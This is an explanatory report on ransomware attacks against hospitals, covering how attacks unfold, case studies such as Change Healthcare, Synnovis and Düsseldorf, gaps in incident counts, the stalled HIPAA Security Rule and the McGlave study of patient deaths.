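# Ransomware against hospitals and health care, and how AI could amplify it

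## How ransomware attacks work and why hospitals are exposed

Ransomware is malicious software that makes files or systems unusable until the victim pays a ransom. It usually does this by encrypting the data with a key that only the attacker holds, according to the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2026). Criminals have used it against many kinds of organization for years, but attacks on health care became common around the time of the COVID-19 pandemic, according to *Hacked to Pieces*, a study of attacks on US hospitals by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay.

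Hospitals now rely on computers for much of their work. The electronic health record holds patients' histories, orders, test results and medication lists, and other systems support imaging, drug dispensing and patient monitoring. When these fail, staff fall back on downtime procedures, the paper-based routines for treating patients without computers. "We are using paper for everything," said a clinical worker at Universal Health Services, a US hospital chain, during a 2020 attack. McGlave and colleagues point out that many attacks cause much less trouble, and some cause none. The worst can stop care for days or weeks, as happened at Change Healthcare, Synnovis and Düsseldorf University Hospital.

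### The business behind the attacks

Many attackers use software that someone else wrote. Under a model known as ransomware-as-a-service, a core group supplies the software and affiliates carry out the attacks for a share of the ransom. An affiliate who can get into a hospital's network therefore does not need to know how to build an encryption program, and the same code appears in many attacks. Health-ISAC (2026), a nonprofit through which health organizations share threat warnings, named Qilin, INC Ransom and SafePay among the groups most active against the sector in 2025.

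Most of the gangs that attack US health care are foreign and primarily Russian-speaking, according to the American Hospital Association (AHA, 2026). Russia, Iran, China and North Korea shelter such criminals, the AHA (2026) wrote a month later, so US police have little power over them. At least some of the targeting is deliberate. McGlave and colleagues cite documents, obtained by journalists and law enforcement, in which large ransomware groups such as Trickbot planned to attack health care during the pandemic.

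### The course of an attack

An attack begins with initial access, the attacker's first foothold in a network. Attackers usually gain it through phishing (a deceptive message that gets someone to reveal a password or run malicious software), stolen passwords or unpatched software flaws. In a 2025 survey of health care providers reported by the trade magazine 24x7, exploited flaws were the most common technical cause, at 33% of incidents. Stolen credentials had been the most common cause in the two previous years.

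Two controls work at this point. Multifactor authentication requires a second proof of identity, such as a code on a phone, so a stolen password alone does not open an account. Patching means installing the manufacturer's fixes for software flaws before someone exploits them. Neither control replaces the other, since an attacker who gets in through a software flaw may never have to log in.

Hospitals struggle with both. Their many staff exchange messages all day while caring for patients, and McGlave and colleagues note that they are not focused on spotting phishing. A second login step slows work on a ward where nurses share workstations. Patching is even harder, because a scanner or infusion pump may stay in use long after the manufacturer has stopped updating its software, and updating a machine can mean taking it out of use. Health-ISAC's 2026 threat report warned about old devices, among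 other risks, according to Healthcare Innovation's *AI-Enabled Attacks Will be a Top Concern for 2026* (2026). Geller (2026), in *Experts say healthcare faces cybersecurity crisis*, reported that funding constraints were one source of the sector's risk. Among organizational reasons for falling victim, providers in the 24x7 survey most often named a lack of people or capacity.

A hospital can do all of this well and still be harmed by an attack on a supplier. AHA describes a "hub-and-spoke" strategy, in which attackers break into a technology company (the hub) and use it to reach the hospitals that are its customers (the spokes). Change Healthcare, which processes medical claims, and Synnovis, which runs pathology laboratories in London, were both suppliers. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Cybersecurity Working Group 2025 Annual Report* (2026) found that incidents involving third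 parties and cloud services grew in 2025.

Once inside, the attacker spreads through the network to find administrators' accounts and the servers that hold records and backups, because one infected office computer is worth little. Network segmentation limits this movement by dividing the network into zones and restricting traffic between them, so that a compromised computer in billing cannot reach the imaging department. But hospitals need to move data between departments. A blood result goes from the laboratory to the electronic health record, then to the ward and perhaps the pharmacy, and every permitted connection is a possible route for an attacker. Mergers enlarge the connected network. In May 2024, a ransomware attack on one national hospital system took electronic health records offline across roughly 140 hospitals.

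Many attackers copy data out of the network before encrypting anything. Stealing data and threatening to publish it is called data extortion, and attackers can do it with or without locking the victim's systems. Hospital files contain medical and financial information, so the threat can put pressure on a hospital even if it can restore every file. Standard controls cannot undo a theft. Multifactor authentication and segmentation reduce what an intruder can reach, and encrypting stored records helps only if the intruder has not taken over an account that can read them. Incidents involving theft can also disrupt care. In October 2026 UNM Health System, home of New Mexico's only Level 1 trauma center, canceled clinic appointments and diverted ambulances while it dealt with an incident involving a claimed theft of patient and employee data, according to EMS1's *Cyberattack forces N.M.'s only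 Level 1 trauma center to divert ambulances* (2026).

The attackers then encrypt the hospital's files. Hospitals often shut down systems the ransomware has not yet reached to keep it from spreading, so the outage can extend beyond the systems it damaged. The most important protection at this stage is an offline backup, a copy of the data that nobody can reach from the network. Attackers look for connected backups and destroy them, since a victim that can restore its own files has less reason to pay. Offline copies take money and staff time to maintain, and medical records change by the minute, so last night's copy lacks this morning's orders. Even with a backup, a large hospital has to restore many systems that depend on one another in the right order, and it will not know how long that takes unless it has practiced.

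Once the systems are down, the attacker demands a ransom. The average demand on health care providers fell from $3.9 million in 2024 to $615,000 in 2025, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). However, a few very large demands can skew an average, and more victims may pay a smaller ransom.

Attackers have leverage over hospitals because care is urgent. A hospital that loses its records still has patients in its beds and more arriving by ambulance. John Riggi, the AHA's cybersecurity adviser, says that gangs choose health care because they hope for a big payout and know that the disruption endangers patients. Errol Weiss, chief security officer of Health-ISAC, also attributes the targeting to the severity of the consequences and denies that health care is the easiest target. Both men represent organizations with an interest in blaming the attacks on hospitals' importance rather than their neglect,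 but independent research gives their view some support. McGlave and colleagues found that the hospitals attacked between 2016 and 2021 treated more patients than other hospitals, were more likely to have an obstetric unit and were less likely to be rural. If weak defenses alone determined which hospitals were attacked, we would expect more of the victims to be small rural hospitals with little money. The finding doesn't settle the matter, because big hospitals also have more employees to deceive and more reporters nearby to notice an attack.

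Downtime procedures reduce this leverage, because a hospital that can treat patients safely using paper records can refuse to pay, or at least wait. But most paper routines suit outages that last hours, and clinicians who trained on electronic records have had little practice working without them. Hospitals neglect rehearsal partly because it takes staff away from their ordinary work. During a 2022 attack on CommonSpirit Health, another large US chain, emergency nurses at one of its hospitals in Washington State reportedly called 911 because they had more patients than they could care for.

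Recovery is slow whether or not the hospital pays, because even with the attacker's key to unlock its files, it still has to find out how the intruder got in and whether they could get back in. Recovery seems to be getting faster. Nearly 60% of providers in the 24x7 survey said they had recovered within a week, up from 21% the year before, though these figures are self-reported and about four in ten still took longer.

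### How many attacks there are

There is no complete count of ransomware attacks on health care. The most careful count for the United States is the THREAT database (Tracking Healthcare Ransomware Events and Traits), which McGlave and colleagues helped build. It contains 374 attacks on US health care providers from 2016 through 2021. Of these, 74 affected hospitals, hitting 163 in all, or roughly 4% of the country's hospitals. The researchers combined records from HackNotice, a company that monitors cyber threats, with the breach reports that providers must file with the federal government, then searched news coverage and public statements for signs of disruption. An attack that appeared in neither of the first two sources would be missing.

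Health-ISAC counted 455 ransomware incidents against health organizations worldwide in 2025, while the FBI, according to the AHA, counted 460 against the health sector in the United States alone. The worldwide count should be the larger one, so at least one of these figures must be incomplete, and probably both are. Counting is difficult partly because much of what outsiders know comes from the criminals. Gangs post victims' names on "leak sites" to put pressure on them, so a victim that pays quickly and quietly may never appear there. Health-ISAC's *H-ISAC TLP Ransomware Data Leak Sites Report* (2025) passes on such posts unverified and warns that the gangs make mistakes and sometimes misname victims. Health-ISAC's announcement of the 455 incidents does not explain how far the count relies on these posts.

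The Health Management Academy, a membership organization for US health systems, counted cyberattacks of any kind, but only those that disrupted care at hospitals. It found 65 between January 2022 and the end of September 2026 (Van Alstin, 2026, *Cyberattacks on hospitals have disrupted patient care 65 times since 2022*). Hospitals switched to paper in 58 of the cases, postponed surgery, treatment or appointments in 28, and diverted ambulances to other emergency departments in 26. Twenty-one of the attacks hit two or more hospitals at once.

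The Academy's count of disruptive attacks peaked in 2023, contrary to the common picture of a steadily worsening problem. It found 11 in 2022, 21 in 2023, 13 in 2024, 12 in 2025 and 8 in the first nine months of 2026. Health data breaches reported to the government kept rising over the same period, reaching 776 in 2025. Hospitals may have become better at keeping care going, or more attackers may now steal data without locking anything. The Academy's method may also explain part of the gap. It left out attacks on suppliers, which by other accounts are the growing part of the problem, and could include only disruptions that became public, so its total is a minimum.

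Many incidents are missing from the official record because the law does not require providers to report them. US providers must report breaches of patient data to HHS, but they have no equivalent duty to report an attack that closes an emergency department without exposing records. The Academy estimated that as many as one in five attacks on hospitals and other care providers never appear on the federal tracker, even after allowing a year for investigation. Those that do appear can be hard to identify as ransomware. According to the AHA, providers have reported more than 3,200 "hacking incidents" since 2020, many of which were ransomware attacks that also involved encryption.

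Victims have reason to say little, because reporting an attack can lead to a federal investigation. HHS had completed 19 investigations into ransomware breaches by April 2026. In September 2026 a gang calling itself Wallstreet claimed an attack on Cedar County Memorial Hospital in Missouri, where an outage had disrupted records, imaging and the routing of emergency patients. The hospital had confirmed neither ransomware nor data theft when DysruptionHub's *Ransomware group claims attack on Missouri’s Cedar County Memorial Hospital* (2026) appeared, so counting it as a ransomware attack means accepting the gang's claim. A separate federal rule, under a law called CIRCIA, would require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents. The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, sent the final text to the White House on October 1, 2026, with its scope still open, according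 to Paubox's *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House* (2026).

### The proposed HIPAA Security Rule

The Security Rule under HIPAA, a 1996 health insurance law, sets a US security standard for electronic patient data. It binds health plans, most providers and the suppliers that handle data for them. Its detailed requirements are either "required" or "addressable", and an organization may leave out an addressable measure if it documents why the measure is not reasonable in its case. In January 2025 the government published a proposed overhaul, HHS's *HIPAA Security Rule To Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025), which would abolish that distinction and make nearly all the requirements compulsory.

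The proposed rule includes several of the controls described above. HHS's fact sheet, *HIPAA Security Rule Notice of Proposed Rulemaking to Strengthen Cybersecurity*, lists multifactor authentication, network segmentation, separate technical controls for backups, encryption of patient data and a scan for software flaws at least every six months. Organizations would need written procedures for restoring important systems within 72 hours. Suppliers would have to verify their safeguards every year and warn their customers within 24 hours of activating a contingency plan. The fact sheet does not mention practicing patient care with paper records, which is the part of preparation that patients would notice first.

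None of this is in force. HHS had planned to issue the final rule in May 2026 but has moved the date to July 2027, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), which cites the government's regulatory agenda. LeadingAge, an association of aging-services providers, says the agenda now classes the rule as a "long-term action," meaning that HHS does not expect to act on it within twelve months. The association describes the dates given for such rules as "typically aspirational."

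In December 2025, more than 100 health care organizations, led by CHIME, an association of hospital technology executives, asked the health secretary to withdraw the proposed HIPAA security rule. Their letter cited the compliance burden and a conflict with the administration's deregulatory policy, according to Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). The EHR Association, which represents makers of electronic health records, objects in *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026) that the proposal tells organizations to follow "authoritative sources" on encryption and passwords without naming any.

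Cost is a serious objection to a mandate. Every hospital would pay for the controls, while only about one in 25 suffered a ransomware attack in the six years that the THREAT database covers, and the hospitals that lack the controls are often the ones least able to buy them. But an attack also burdens other hospitals. McGlave and colleagues found that nearby hospitals take in most of the patients the attacked hospital cannot treat, and that about one in four US hospital markets felt such effects between 2016 and 2021. A hospital that weighs only its own losses will therefore spend too little on security. This is the usual economic argument for a mandate, and it also supports public funding to go with one. However, the Health Sector Coordinating Council reports that in 2025 the federal government cut resources at CISA and ended the advisory council through which it had worked with industry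 on protecting critical infrastructure.

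## How care stopped at Change Healthcare, Synnovis and Düsseldorf University Hospital

The attacks on Change Healthcare and Synnovis disrupted hospitals, clinics and pharmacies whose own networks were working. Those providers had outsourced essential work, claims processing to Change Healthcare and blood testing to Synnovis, and could not quickly take it back. Düsseldorf University Hospital lost its own servers and had to turn emergency patients away. Investigators did not establish that the Düsseldorf attack killed a patient, though news reports often describe it as the first to do so.

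### Change Healthcare: the payment intermediary

When an American sees a doctor, the doctor usually bills an insurer through a claims clearinghouse. The clearinghouse collects claims from many providers, sends each to the right insurer in a standard electronic format, and returns the insurer's response. Receptionists and pharmacists use the same connection to check, while the patient waits, whether the insurance is valid and how much the patient owes.

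Change Healthcare, part of the insurance and health services company UnitedHealth Group, runs the largest clearinghouse in the United States. It handles about 15 billion transactions a year and over half of the country's medical claims, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), which sets out the allegations of providers suing the company. The providers also allege that many large health plans accept claims only through Change, so a clinic could not simply switch to a competitor. Some providers depended on Change indirectly, through another billing company.

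In *Testimony of Andrew Witty* (2024), UnitedHealth's chief executive told Congress how the break-in happened. On February 12, 2024, criminals used stolen credentials to log in to a remote-access portal that lacked multifactor authentication. Company policy required multifactor authentication on all internet-facing systems, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The gang, known as ALPHV or BlackCat, copied data for nine days and encrypted Change's systems on February 21.

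UnitedHealth then disconnected Change's data centers, which cut off everyone who relied on the clearinghouse. Witty said disconnecting them kept the malware from spreading to the rest of the company or to its customers, and that no evidence of spread had emerged. The providers allege that Change kept its backups where the attackers could disable them, and that separate backups would have made the shutdown unnecessary.

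Patients felt the effects first at the pharmacy. A pharmacist who could not confirm a patient's insurance could hand over the drug and hope to be paid later, ask for the full price, or send the patient away. Members of Congress complained at a House hearing that constituents had gone without their prescriptions (Morse, *UnitedHealth Group CEO Andrew Witty grilled on Change cyberattack*). UnitedHealth restored pharmacy claims processing first. Witty testified that by March 7, two weeks after the encryption, 99% of the pharmacies that had used the system could process claims again.

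The loss of payments affected care more slowly. Doctors could still treat patients but could not bill for the work. The providers' lawsuit describes billions of dollars in delayed reimbursement and practices that could not pay staff or rent. Some cut staffing, and others moved employees from patient care to paperwork. The American Hospital Association (2024) called the attack the most consequential ever on US health care. In its March 2024 survey of nearly 1,000 hospitals, 94% reported financial damage and 74% a direct effect on patient care. The association was seeking help for its members at the time, and hospitals with nothing to report may have been less likely to answer, but the figures are plausible given the clearinghouse's size.

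To help fill the gap, UnitedHealth had advanced providers more than $6.5 billion in early payments and interest-free loans by April 26. About a third of the loans went to hospitals and health centers that serve poorer patients. UnitedHealth's lending eventually reached nearly $9 billion. Witty conceded that some early offers were too small because the company could not see how much business a provider normally did with other insurers. Providers have since disputed the company's collection of the loans, saying it had promised not to ask for repayment until their business was back to normal.

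Full recovery took much longer than the pharmacy repairs. Change first told providers that the outage would last "at least through the day." When Witty testified on May 1, medical claims were flowing at close to normal levels, partly because providers had found other routes, and Change's payment processing had reached about 86% of its earlier volume. Cloud systems had come back quickly, but older data centers with layers of outdated technology delayed the rest, and Witty said the company had to rebuild the platform from scratch. In the complaint that the court considered in December 2025, the providers still alleged that some systems had never fully returned.

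Witty decided to pay the ransom, which he confirmed was $22 million, but the payment did not secure the data. A second *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) from the Minnesota court recounts the patients' allegations that the affiliate who worked with ALPHV kept a copy, and that a ransomware group later posted screenshots of it and tried to extort more money. Witty testified that he could not guarantee that no copies remained. Ransomware-as-a-service makes this outcome more likely, because paying the core group gives the victim no control over an affiliate who feels cheated or wants more money.

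UnitedHealth's latest estimate, published by the federal health department, is that the breach affected about 192.7 million people, more than half the US population. The figure counts people whose data the attackers may have taken, so it doesn't measure how many missed a prescription or an appointment.

Litigation over the attack was still at an early stage in 2026. Federal courts had gathered the patients' and providers' suits before Judge Donovan Frank in Minnesota. In December 2025, he ruled on UnitedHealth's motions to dismiss them. The patients can pursue negligence claims but lost others, including one for breach of contract, according to MLex's *Change Healthcare data breach claims narrowed, not eliminated, by US judge* (2025). The providers can pursue negligence, breach of contract and several other claims, although most of that ruling so far covers only six providers. At this stage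 a judge assumes the plaintiffs' account is true, so Frank has not decided whether UnitedHealth was careless.

The providers' most unusual claim is public nuisance, which more often covers hazards such as pollution. Frank acknowledged that no court had discussed public nuisance in a data breach case before, but he let the claim proceed because the providers plausibly alleged that poor security and the shutdown had kept a considerable number of people from getting care. If the claim succeeds at trial, a supplier on which the whole system depends could owe damages for more than broken contracts.

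No trial was near, however. In April 2026 the parties were still discussing whether the court could decide any legal questions before they exchanged evidence (Frank, *Pretrial Order No. 31*, 2026). The court held another status conference on June 18 and scheduled the next for July (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Court Minutes*, 2026). Related cases were before 18 state judges when Frank (2026) wrote to them in January. A state court allowed one of these cases, a suit by Nebraska's attorney general, to proceed (Insurance Journal, *Nebraska Court Allows Data Privacy Lawsuit Against Change Healthcare to Proceed*, 2025). In August two shareholder groups accused UnitedHealth of ignoring the security lapses that led to the attack (Hughes, *Investor suit says UnitedHealth ignored governance, cybersecurity gaps for years*, 2026).

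### Synnovis: the shared laboratory

Synnovis tests blood, urine and tissue for hospitals and family doctors in southeast London. Two hospital trusts, King's College Hospital and Guy's and St Thomas', own it jointly with the laboratory company SYNLAB. A ransomware attack on June 3, 2024, sharply reduced the number of tests Synnovis could process. BeyondMachines' *Multiple London hospitals impacted by ransomware attack on Synnovis* (2024) attributes the attack to the Qilin gang. NHS England, which runs the health service in England, has published a long account of the incident, *Synnovis cyber incident* (2025), but it does not explain how the attackers got in.

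The hospitals still had their wards, surgeons and emergency departments, but much of medicine depends on blood tests. Before an operation that may involve heavy bleeding, the laboratory identifies the patient's blood group and checks that donated blood will not cause a dangerous reaction. Doctors also check blood counts before many rounds of chemotherapy, because the drugs can leave a patient unable to fight infection. Without timely results, a surgeon may have to postpone an operation even when the theater and staff are ready.

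In the first week hospitals postponed more than 800 planned operations, including 97 cancer treatments and five caesarean sections, according to Digital Health's *More than 800 operations postponed since London cyber attack* (2024). They also sent 18 donated organs to other hospitals. In the second week they postponed a further 111 cancer treatments and diverted 46 organs, according to Digital Health's *Thousands of appointments postponed since Synnovis cyber attack* (2024). Other hospitals could use the organs, but patients waiting at the two trusts may have lost a chance at a transplant.

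The same loss of testing caused the shortage of O-type blood. When staff cannot quickly match blood to a patient, they use type O, because O-negative red cells are safe for almost anyone and O-positive cells for most people. Hospitals therefore needed type O, which they normally save for emergencies, for patients who could otherwise have received their own type. The health service appealed for O-positive and O-negative donors, according to Jersey Evening Post's *Thousands of hospital appointments and procedures postponed after cyber attack* (2024). When the article appeared in early July, pathology services were running at 54% of their earlier capacity.

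NHS England counted postponements at the two trusts every week. Its *Update on cyber incident* (2024) of September 26 reported a cumulative total of 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures. NHS England warned that trusts had not validated the figures. Its 2025 account gives the total as more than 11,000. The weekly counts below come from NHS England's updates and press reports of them, including Healthcare Management's *NHS England London gives update on cyber attack*.

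| Week in 2024 | Outpatient appointments postponed | Planned procedures postponed | Source |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| June 3–9 | about 700 | 814 | Digital Health; NHS England |
| June 10–16 | 1,294 | 320 | Digital Health |
| June 24–30 | 1,517 | 136 | Jersey Evening Post |
| July 22–28 | 1,074 | 52 | NHS England |
| August 12–18 | 29 | 3 | Healthcare Management |
| September 16–22 | 6 | 5 | NHS England |

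Operations recovered much faster than outpatient clinics, probably because hospitals kept their limited testing for the patients who needed it most. Postponed procedures fell by more than 80% within a month, while clinics were still losing over 1,000 appointments a week in late July. Other parts of the health service also helped. Jane Fryer, medical director of NHS London, credited "mutual aid arrangements" with keeping planned operations and transplants going.

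Synnovis had to rebuild more than 60 core laboratory systems. It finished by mid-August, and family doctors in Bexley, Lewisham and Greenwich began sending it their tests again. The transfusion systems were still not back in late September, and the appeal for type O donors continued. Synnovis restored all services by December 2024, six months after the attack.

On June 20, 2024, the attackers published the data they had stolen. BeyondMachines reported that it came to almost 400 gigabytes and included patients' names, dates of birth and descriptions of blood tests. Publication suggests that the gang had not received what it wanted, though Change's experience shows that paying does not guarantee that stolen data stays unpublished. Synnovis obtained a court injunction against anyone using or further publishing the files, but an injunction is of limited use against criminals abroad. Because the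 files were fragmented, Synnovis then needed more than a year to work out whose data they contained. In November 2025 it was still notifying hospitals and clinics, which would have to decide which patients to tell.

The counts of postponed care do not show how many patients became sicker while they waited. In June 2025, King's College Hospital disclosed the most serious known case, a patient who had died unexpectedly during the attack. Its patient safety investigation found that several factors contributed to the death, including a long wait for a blood test result because of the disruption at Synnovis. The hospital did not say that the patient would have lived if the result had arrived on time.

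### Düsseldorf: the hospital itself

The attack on Düsseldorf University Hospital in September 2020 seems to have been a mistake. Investigators suspected that the attackers meant to hit the affiliated Heinrich Heine University, The Local reported. The attackers exploited a software weakness and encrypted about 30 of the hospital's servers. The hospital closed its emergency department and canceled hundreds of operations and other procedures, according to Computer Weekly's *German authorities probe ransomware hospital death*. It also lost its connection to the ambulance network.

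Police contacted the attackers and told them that they had hit a hospital and were endangering patients. The attackers withdrew their demand and supplied a key to unlock the data, then became unreachable, SecurityWeek reported. Even with the key, the hospital could treat patients at no more than half its usual capacity while Germany's federal cybersecurity agency worked on decrypting the files, according to *German hospital ransomware attack (2020)*, a case study from CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated research center. Many systems were still offline more than a week after the attack.

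On the night of September 11, an ambulance was taking a woman with an aortic aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in the body's main artery, to Düsseldorf University Hospital. The hospital could not take her, so the crew drove her to Wuppertal, about 32 kilometers away. Doctors there began treating her about an hour later than they otherwise could have, and she died shortly afterward. A spokesman for Wuppertal's prosecutors told the newspaper *Bild* that the hacking had made her planned treatment in Düsseldorf impossible, as Fortune (2020) reported.

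The state justice ministry suggested that the delay had led to the patient's death, according to DW's *Police probe lethal cyberattack on hospital* (2020), and prosecutors in Cologne opened an inquiry into negligent homicide. Many news outlets treated the link as settled, including Computer Weekly, which wrote that the attackers had "indirectly caused the death of a patient." The early reports disagreed even on basic facts. DW put Wuppertal roughly 60 kilometers away, and Computer Weekly reported that she died on the way.

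The attack had clearly delayed her treatment, but for a homicide case prosecutors needed to show that the delay had caused her death. One of them, Christoph Hebbecker, told the news agency AFP that they were examining "whether there is a criminal connection" between the hacking and the death, according to The Local. Such a connection is hard to prove for a patient with an aortic aneurysm, because a burst aneurysm often kills even when surgeons act quickly.

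By November 12, 2020, the authorities had dropped the homicide part of the case after concluding that the woman's medical condition was the sole cause of her death, according to a post on a data-recovery company's blog (Havryliuk, 2020, *Ransomware Attack Reportedly Linked to Hospital Patient Death*). They continued to investigate the hacking. The Düsseldorf case is therefore not a proven ransomware death, although people still cite it as one.

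The finding covers one patient, so closing the emergency department may still have done harm. The prosecutors also applied a different standard from the King's College Hospital investigation. Patient safety reviewers look for anything that contributed to a death so that the hospital can prevent another, while prosecutors have to prove that a particular person's act caused it. A delay in care can easily meet the first standard and fail the second, so counting only deaths that end in a conviction would miss most of the harm.

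### New Mexico and Guadeloupe in fall 2026

A similar cyberattack hit the University of New Mexico's hospitals and health sciences campus on October 26, 2026. The hospitals limited new patients from 12:30 to 2:30 p.m. and suspended outpatient surgery for the rest of the day (UNM Health Sciences Center, 2026). Staff received alerts to turn off and unplug every desktop computer, according to *University of New Mexico hospital diverts ambulances after cyberattack* (Greig, 2026). Two days later, the university said that all facilities were working and that it had not paid a ransom.

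A new ransomware gang called BYOD took credit and claimed to have compromised 36,000 machines. Officials said the attack had reached only end-user devices and no core servers (EMS1, *N.M. hospital denies ransom payment after cyberattack diverts ambulances*, 2026). If they are right, that would help explain why the hospitals recovered in days, while an attack on the University of Mississippi Medical Center earlier in the year disrupted care for weeks. The university's spokesperson did not answer when Greig asked whether the incident involved ransomware.

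Like the Düsseldorf attackers, BYOD said it had not known it was endangering patients. It apologized and offered the decryption keys for free, according to *University of New Mexico restores hospital systems, urges no contact with hackers* (Greig, 2026). But it kept the data it claimed to have stolen and asked individuals for $2,500 to destroy their personal information.

The attack on the University Hospital of Guadeloupe, the largest hospital on the French Caribbean island, was more disruptive. On Saturday evening, November 21, computers and telephones failed while the hospital was moving to a new site. According to *Une cyberattaque frappe le CHU de Guadeloupe en plein déménagement* (Loupia, 2026), the hospital activated its emergency plan and postponed less urgent care. Staff wrote on paper and sent couriers between departments. The hospital suspended radiation therapy over safety concerns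 and canceled Monday's chemotherapy, but kept emergency care, dialysis and urgent heart procedures running.

France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, said the incident appeared to involve ransomware. *Suspected ransomware attack disrupts cancer treatments, surgeries at Guadeloupe hospital* (Antoniuk, 2026) reported on November 25 that ANSSI investigators were examining whether the attackers had entered through an IT supplier that had reportedly been breached months earlier. If they did, the Guadeloupe attack combines the two kinds of failure, because a supplier's weakness let the attackers in and the hospital then lost its own systems. Hospital management said it had received no ransom demand and would not pay one. It was not yet known whether the attackers had stolen data.

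Neither Greig nor Antoniuk reported anyone attributing these attacks to AI. That does not rule out its use, since a victim can often see what an intruder did without knowing what tools the intruder used to plan it.

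## What the studies show about harm to patients

The inquiries into the deaths in Düsseldorf and London showed how hard it is to prove that a ransomware attack killed a particular patient. The best-known American case ended without a ruling. Nicko Silar was born on July 17, 2019, at Springhill Medical Center in Mobile, Alabama, during an attack that kept the hospital's computers offline for eight days. She was born with the umbilical cord around her neck, suffered severe brain damage, and died nine months later.

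Her mother, Teiranni Kidd, sued. According to The HIPAA Journal's *Lawsuit Alleges Ransomware Attack Resulted in Hospital Baby Death*, she alleged that the outage had cut off the fetal heart readings at the nurses' station, leaving only a paper record at the bedside and fewer people watching it. She also said that nobody had told her about the attack and that she would have chosen another hospital if she had known. According to SecureWorld (2024), the attending doctor texted the nurse manager that she would have performed a caesarean section if she had seen the readings, and added, "This was preventable." The hospital denied wrongdoing.

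The two sides settled on April 15, 2024, two weeks before the trial was due, for an undisclosed sum. McGee (2024) reports in *Hospital Allegedly Skirting Ransomware Death Suit Settlement* that a month later Kidd's lawyers told the court the hospital was refusing to pay unless she accepted new terms. The settlement did not establish whether the outage caused the baby's death. The doctor's message is strong evidence that the outage mattered, but a jury would still have had to decide whether staff should have caught the problem from the paper record and whether an earlier operation would have saved the baby.

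Researchers can get around this difficulty by testing whether patients in attacked hospitals died more often than similar patients elsewhere, which doesn't require knowing what would have happened to any one patient.

### The main study of deaths

The most thorough comparison is *Hacked to Pieces*, which McGlave and colleagues published in final form in the *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy* in 2026. They linked their database of attacks to claims from Medicare, the US government insurance program mainly for people aged 65 and over. Medicare pays for hospital stays across the country, so its claims show which of its patients were in each hospital on the day of an attack and which of them left alive. The claims also remain available when an attack hits the hospital's own records.

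Attacked hospitals treated 17–24% fewer patients in the first week and recovered within three weeks, according to the study abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). In an earlier working paper, McGlave and colleagues found that emergency departments received 26% fewer patients by ambulance and outpatient imaging revenue fell by 44%, while the number of clinicians at work did not change.

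It was unclear whether patients would die as a result of the attacks. The researchers cite earlier work showing that American hospitals often overtreat people, so losing some tests and procedures for a week might do little harm.

The drop in arrivals makes it harder to measure an attack's effect on deaths. Diverting ambulances changes a hospital's mix of patients, and in the working paper the share of patients admitted with heart attacks, strokes and sepsis fell during the first week. If the death rate then fell, it might be because the sickest people had gone elsewhere. The researchers therefore followed patients who were already in the hospital when staff discovered the attack. Neither these patients nor their doctors could have chosen the hospital with the attack in mind.

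The researchers used a method called difference-in-differences. They compared patients who were still in the hospital on the day of the attack with patients who had been admitted in the previous five weeks and had already left. The first group is sicker, because people who recover quickly go home, so it would have a higher death rate even without an attack. To find out how much higher, the researchers made the same comparison on the same dates at hospitals that had not been attacked. The gap in death rates was 2.8 percentage points at those hospitals and about 4.0 points at the attacked ones. The difference, 1.2 points, is the estimated effect of the attack before adjusting for the patients' age, illnesses and treatment. With those adjustments it is 1.27 points.

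This calculation removes any lasting difference between the hospitals, such as one having a better intensive care unit. It assumes that the two gaps would have been equal without the attack. Nobody can observe whether that is true, so the choice of comparison hospitals matters. The researchers used two groups. The first was 873 hospitals in the same states as the attacked ones and matched to resemble them, but in different regional markets, so that diverted patients would not affect them. The second was hospitals that criminals attacked at least five weeks later. These probably resemble the attacked hospitals more closely, since they too were eventually attacked.

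Compared with the first group, in-hospital mortality rose by 1.27 percentage points relative to an average of 3.74%, an increase of 34%. Compared with the second, it rose by 1.40 points relative to an average of 3.64%, an increase of 38%. If 200 Medicare patients are in a hospital when an attack begins, a 1.27-point increase means about 2.5 more of them would die there than if there had been no attack.

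### How firm the result is

The percentages overstate the relative effect on the patients concerned. The 3.74% death rate is an average over everyone in the comparison, including the healthier people who had already gone home. Judging from the 2.8-point gap, patients still in the hospital on a given day normally die at a rate closer to 6%, so an extra 1.27 points is an increase of about a fifth. The estimate of 2.5 extra deaths per 200 patients does not change.

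The table shows how the estimate varies with the version of the study and the comparison group. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the standard errors that McGlave and colleagues report. If a range includes zero, the data are consistent with no effect.

| Change in deaths, in percentage points | Against unattacked hospitals in the same state | Against hospitals attacked later |
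|---|---:|---:|
| In hospital, working paper | 0.77 (−0.05 to 1.59) | 1.23 (0.31 to 2.15) |
| In hospital, published study | 1.27 (0.41 to 2.13) | 1.40 (0.52 to 2.28) |
| In hospital, published study without the two largest attacks | 1.15 (−0.03 to 2.33) | 1.26 (0.14 to 2.38) |
| Within 30 days, working paper | 0.17 (−0.83 to 1.17) | 0.29 (−0.77 to 1.35) |

The two largest attacks, on Universal Health Services and Hackensack, hit many hospitals at once. Leaving them out makes the estimate less certain, as expected with fewer patients, but barely lowers it, so a single disaster does not explain the finding.

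The estimated increase in deaths depends partly on which hospitals the attacked ones are compared with. The working paper used all unattacked hospitals in the same state outside the attacked hospital's own market, and found an increase of 0.77 points (P=0.07, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance). The published study used matched hospitals instead and found an increase of 1.27 points. Matching is a sensible improvement, because attacked hospitals were larger and far less likely to be small rural ones. Two other findings support a real effect. The published estimate stays between 1.18 and 1.27 points however many patient characteristics the researchers adjust for. And in the working paper, deaths rose more, by 1.28 to 1.87 points, in the 31 attacks that news reports linked to diverted ambulances or delayed care.

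The strongest reason for doubt is that the working paper found no clear increase in deaths within 30 days (the last row of the table), which include deaths soon after leaving the hospital. Suppose an attack delays a dying patient's move to a hospice, and she dies on the ward instead of a week later in the hospice. That adds one in-hospital death without changing the number of deaths within 30 days. If the 30-day effect were truly zero, the attacks would mostly have changed where people died, or brought their deaths forward by days or weeks.

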